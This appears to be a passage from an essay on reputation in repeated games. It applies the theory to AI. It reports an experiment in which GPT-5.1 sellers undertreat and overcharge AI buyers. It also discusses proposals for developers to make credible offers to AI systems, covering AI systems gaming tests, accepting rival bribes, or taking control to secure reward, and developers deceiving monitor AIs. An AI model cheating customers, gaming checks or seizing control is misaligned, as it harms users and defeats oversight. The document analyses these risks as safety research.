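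Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting they looked for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance. A fully myopic agent wouldn't worry about what its employer might do later, so it would report the interview if reporting brought even a small reward now.

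## What protects the short-run side

A customer who buys only once has no reason to refuse premium from a firm that supplies high quality 51 per cent of the time, but someone who acts for all the customers does. For example, suppose an operator runs thousands of short-lived AI instances that each make one purchase. She reviews the whole record and cares about later purchases, so she can tell the instances to buy basic until quality is high at least 75 per cent of the time.

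If the firm holds out, its best choice is to supply low quality to the basic buyers. Compared with the 51 per cent arrangement, the operator loses 0.53 a round during this standoff and the firm loses 1.49. Once the firm gives in, the operator gains 0.72 a round and the firm loses 0.24. So the firm loses more than the operator during the standoff and has less to gain from winning it.

The rule works only if the firm knows about it and the instances follow it. A myopic instance gives up 0.02 by refusing the firm's offer, so the operator has to reward refusals immediately, as the overseer does under MONA. Because the instances share a rule, anyone who deceives the operator or finds a gap in her rule can exploit all of them at once.

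### Why a patient opponent is harder to win over

A firm can win over short-sighted customers by supplying high quality until they expect it. A patient customer, such as the operator, may expect high quality and still buy the basic product, because she also considers how the firm would react if she switched.

Suppose the customer suspects that the firm will supply high quality only while she buys basic, and will switch to low quality forever once she buys premium. Basic earns her 2 a round. If her suspicion is right, premium earns her 3 once and 1 in every later round. If it is wrong, premium earns her 3 every round. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, she stays with basic if she thinks her suspicion is at least 56 per cent likely to be right. Seeing more high quality while she buys basic won't reassure her, because a firm with this hidden plan would supply it too. Wolitzky explains that while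 the opponent holds back, the long-run player can't show what it would do if the opponent gave way.

Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, identifies the games where the opponent has nothing worse to fear than the long-run player's commitment. In these games, the action that the long-run player would most like to commit to already holds the opponent to its minmax payoff. A patient enough long-run player therefore gets at least nearly its full commitment payoff. The chain-store game qualifies because a rival facing a chain committed to fighting can get at most 0, its minmax payoff.

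The product-choice game does not qualify, because a firm committed to high quality gives the customer 3, and she could be held to 1. Only low quality holds her to 1, so the firm is guaranteed only the 1 it could always get. The customer's patience removes the firm's guarantee of nearly 2, but she may also lose the premium purchases that would have benefited both of them.

Even a weak suspicion can lower the long-run player's payoff in such games. An earlier version of the paper, Schmidt (1992), gives an example in which commitment would earn the long-run player 10 a round. The opponent believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the long-run player is a type that would punish any change in the opponent's behaviour. In one equilibrium, the opponent therefore gives the desired response in only 19 rounds out of 20, and the long-run player averages 9.5 however patient it is. *Reputation in perturbed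 repeated games* finds that the long-run player's guaranteed payoff is generally lower against a patient opponent than against short-run ones, and that imitating more complicated types doesn't raise it.

### How patient each side has to be

A patient rival is harder to discourage even in the chain-store game. Suppose that one company owns all the rival shops and the game has no fixed end. If it enters and the chain fights, the company loses 0.5. If the chain gives in, the company can hope to earn 0.5 in that round and every later one, for a total of 0.5/(1 − δ). Assume the company thinks the chain will give in either now or never. Entering is then worthwhile if the probability that the chain gives in is at least

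(1 − δ) / (2 − δ)

When the chain fights instead, its reputation rises, but the more the company expected a fight, the less it rises. The last column shows how many fights a chain with a reputation of 1/10 might need before the company stops entering.

| Company's δ | Chance of the chain giving in that justifies entry | Fights at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 11 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 101 | 231 |

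Schmidt's general limit is even larger, because it allows for a company that expects the chain to give in later. The guarantee is worth little unless the chain is far more patient than the company. The company may also average more than 0, because it can earn something in the early rounds, which matter little to a very patient chain but more to the company.

The company could build a reputation too. If it were committed to entering every time, the chain could get no more than its own minmax payoff of 0. Schmidt finds that the advantage goes to the side that is sufficiently more patient or sufficiently more likely to be committed. An operator could therefore strengthen her position by publishing a rule that her instances can't override.

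When both sides are equally patient, reputation can fail even if they want the same thing. In Wolitzky's example, two players each earn 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Even though each sees a small chance that the other is committed to B, there are equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. One player is patient enough to keep demonstrating B, but the other is patient enough to wait for more proof. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, prove a similar result for a wide class of games in which only one player might be committed. As the chance of commitment shrinks and both players become more patient, some equilibria hold the possibly committed player close to its minmax payoff.

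### How noise helps the more patient side

The reputation result holds again if the long-run player sees the opponent's actions only through noisy signals and is much more patient than the opponent. Suppose the firm sometimes mistakes a basic purchase for a premium one. If it secretly planned to punish premium purchases, it would sometimes punish a basic buyer too. A customer who sees many rounds without such a punishment can conclude that the firm probably has no such plan.

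Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, show that noise can help even when both sides are equally patient, but only in some games, including the one with B. There, a player who might be committed to B could end up with almost nothing if observation is perfect. With even a little noise in observing the other player's actions, such a player is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 1 if patient.

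Being patient doesn't necessarily protect a customer. If the firm is much more patient than she is, it can build a reputation for a whole plan, including threats. It could threaten permanent low quality to hold her to a payoff barely above 1, whereas a short-sighted customer would get at least about 1.5 from buying premium. *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* describes guarantees of this kind against a single opponent, but finds that several long-lived opponents can severely restrict a dominant player's ability to build a reputation. Several independent operators might therefore be safer than one, although the result doesn't establish this for AI systems.

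### What a record needs to show

An instance with no memory depends on someone else's record of the firm's conduct. The record has to identify the firm reliably, so that the firm can't escape a bad history by changing its name, and it has to cover whatever the customer cares about. In Wolitzky's example, diners want a cook who is both skilled and hard-working. Years of hard work can convince them that the cook will keep working hard, but not necessarily that the cook is skilled. Wolitzky reports a result by Pei that restores the guarantee when customers have only two choices and, roughly, more skilled cooks find hard work more worthwhile.

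A record with too much detail can hurt customers, as in the honest mechanic's case, and so can one with too little, as with Best and Quigley's summary ratings. To protect themselves, customers therefore need to know both how accurate the record is and what the long-run player would do to improve it.

### A market of language models

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested whether being able to recognize sellers protects AI buyers. In each simulated market, four copies of GPT-5.1 acted as sellers and four as buyers for 16 rounds. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be small or big, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either kind. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead leave the market and get 1.6.

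Sellers could cheat by undertreating a big problem, overtreating a small one, or overcharging by asking the expensive price for the cheap treatment. In some markets, buyers could recognize each seller from round to round and remember their own dealings with it, while in others the sellers' labels changed every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else.

The researchers also varied the sellers' instructions. The table shows how often buyers received each kind of bad treatment, first when they could not recognize sellers and then when they could.

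| Seller's instructions | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 99.8% → 86.7% | 61.5% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Maximize own payoff | 100% → 100% | 99.4% → 95.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Care only about fairness | 1.7% → 4.6% | 3.8% → 20.6% | 25.9% → 24.8% |
| Maximize joint payoff | 6.4% → 3.4% | 7.1% → 7.0% | 8.9% → 31.9% |

Recognition reduced undertreatment by sellers with no stated goal, but they overcharged more. Undertreatment also fell among sellers instructed to maximize joint payoff, but their overtreatment more than tripled. The instructions made far more difference than recognition did. In an earlier experiment with people, recognition reduced both undertreatment, from 73 to 64 per cent, and overcharging, from 79 to 62 per cent.

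These rates cover only the buyers each seller attracted, and one seller often attracted about three of the four buyers. Erlei and Meub also asked every seller how it would treat all four. By this measure, recognition slightly reduced planned overcharging by sellers with no stated goal, even though their actual overcharging rose. Among fairness-minded sellers, recognition raised planned overtreatment by about 22 percentage points.

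The income figures are harder to interpret. Buyers facing sellers that maximized their own payoff earned 2.50 a round without recognition and only 0.87 with it, but most of this difference seems to come from the mix of problems. The sellers undertreated every big problem in both cases, and the average price rose only from 3.95 to 4.11. The reported incomes and prices imply that about 69 per cent of treated buyers had small problems without recognition and 48 per cent with it. With an even mix, buyers would have averaged about 1.05 and 0.89 per purchase, and would have done better to leave the market in both cases.

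The buyers stayed because they paid attention to prices and largely ignored the sellers' incentives. They kept returning to sellers that cheated them as long as prices were low, so sellers had little reason to improve. Letting buyers see which treatment they had received prevented overcharging, but sellers with no stated goal still undertreated almost every big problem. A liability rule, which required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, worked better in a one-round version of the market. Undertreatment disappeared and every buyer took part, although selfish sellers still overcharged. The rule worked even though buyers didn't understand the sellers' incentives, but it requires someone who can verify the result and enforce the rule.

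The experiment tested only one model, and only with a private memory, so it doesn't show what a public record would do. Standard theory also predicts no benefit from reputation here if everyone knows the sellers' goals, because everyone knows when the last round is.

Buyers could also limit such losses by using a suitable learning rule. Over a long enough game, any no-regret rule would earn these buyers at least about 1.6, the payoff they could get by always leaving. A no-swap-regret rule would also prevent a patient seller from earning much more than its Stackelberg payoff. But 16 rounds may be too few for buyers to learn much with either kind of rule.

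### The developer as the long-run player

A developer deals with its AI systems for years, while each instance may care only about its current task. If so, the developer is in the firm's position and could benefit from a record of keeping its word. Mallen's Redwood Research proposals for managing fitness-seekers use this in two ways.

One protection is to describe rewards truthfully. Mallen suggests reserving a section of the prompt for information that the AI can always trust. If a developer wrote there that it would reward safety research only after a thorough review, a fitness-seeker might start trying to satisfy those reviewers with little or no retraining. This helps only if the reviewers can recognize good work, because a fitness-seeker has no reason to do well in ways that have no chance of being checked.

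The other approach is to give easily satisfied systems most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. Suppose a system gets no benefit from more than 10 units of reward. If it has 6, a rival can tempt it with another 4, but if it already has 10, a rival has nothing to add, even in secret. The rival could still tempt it if it doubted that the developer would keep providing the reward. Mallen hopes that a satisfied system that otherwise wants to help its developers might also stop gaming its tests and do the work they intended.

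Mallen warns that satisfying a system could make it less useful or strengthen any more ambitious goals it has. Requiring the system only to "appear to cooperate" is also a weak condition, since the developer can withhold a reward only for misconduct it notices. Mallen doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. A sufficiently capable system might decide that taking control is a more reliable way to secure its reward than trusting people to keep providing it.

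### What makes an offer good enough

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith says that a developer making a credible offer to an AI has to do two things: make the reward likely to arrive, and give the AI enough evidence that it will. He is more optimistic about immediate rewards inside the developer's own systems, which the developer controls. Whether a promise for the distant future is kept depends on laws, institutions and who holds power by then, though binding legal commitments might help.

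The developer also has to offer something the AI wants, which is difficult if it doesn't understand the AI's goals. Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for many goals, such as a limited amount of computing power. Another option is to store a copy of the AI and reward it later, when researchers understand its goals better, but a fully myopic system would ignore the promise of a later reward.

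The reward has to be large enough as well. Suppose that an AI can help either the developer or a rival, that the two cost it the same effort, and that it cares only about the reward. It helps the developer if

p × D > q × R

where D and R are the values of the two rewards to the AI, and p and q are the probabilities it gives to receiving them. If the rival offers 10 and the AI gives it a 50 per cent chance of paying, the developer has to offer more than 5.6 when p is 0.9. If p falls to 0.1, the developer has to offer more than 50.

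Carlsmith warns that a rival could start a bidding war. An AI with unlimited ambitions might demand more than its developer is willing to give, so he expects offers to work best on goals that are short-term or easy to satisfy. But a rival can satisfy these goals easily too. If the AI can use at most 10 and believes its developer only 10 per cent of the time, the developer can't make up for that doubt by offering more. Its best offer is worth 1 to the AI, while the rival's is worth 5.

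Mallen proposes training AIs to respond only to incentives from their developers. For example, different people could design the rewards for several copies of an AI in situations that look identical. The developer would then deploy only the copy trained on the rewards the developer designed. An AI that wanted to be that copy would have a reason to ignore everyone else's rewards.

### What one lie can cost

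Mallen doubts that a developer could deceive a deployed AI for long, even one that has learned to trust the developer's descriptions. He expects advanced AIs to keep learning during deployment, if only through shared notes, so they would probably discover the lie and stop trusting later descriptions and offers. The developer would lose its reputation much as a firm does under grim trigger. An AI with no memory couldn't hold the lie against the developer or remember its years of honesty.

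Safety testing makes this harder. Developers test AIs with false information and honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Carlsmith points out that an AI used to such tests may not believe a real offer, and that some researchers have made AIs offers they did not intend to honour. If nine in ten of the offers an AI sees are tests that won't be honoured, and it can't tell them from real ones, it should give even a real offer only a 10 per cent chance of being honoured.

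Carlsmith suggests that developers avoid deceiving AIs in the kinds of situations where they will later need the AIs' trust. Developers could also put evidence of their promises in public records that are hard to fake, have staff take lie-detector tests, or keep one communication channel that nobody uses for deception. This channel would let developers keep using deceptive tests elsewhere, but only if the AI could be sure that a message came through it.

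Even Mallen thinks a developer might want to deceive its AIs into overestimating the developer's chances of staying in control, so that a rival's promises seem less likely to be kept. He expects this to have undesirable side effects and would mainly consider it for AIs that monitor other AIs. But a monitor that discovered the deception would have less reason to believe the developer's next offer, and the developer would be relying on that monitor to report other AIs.
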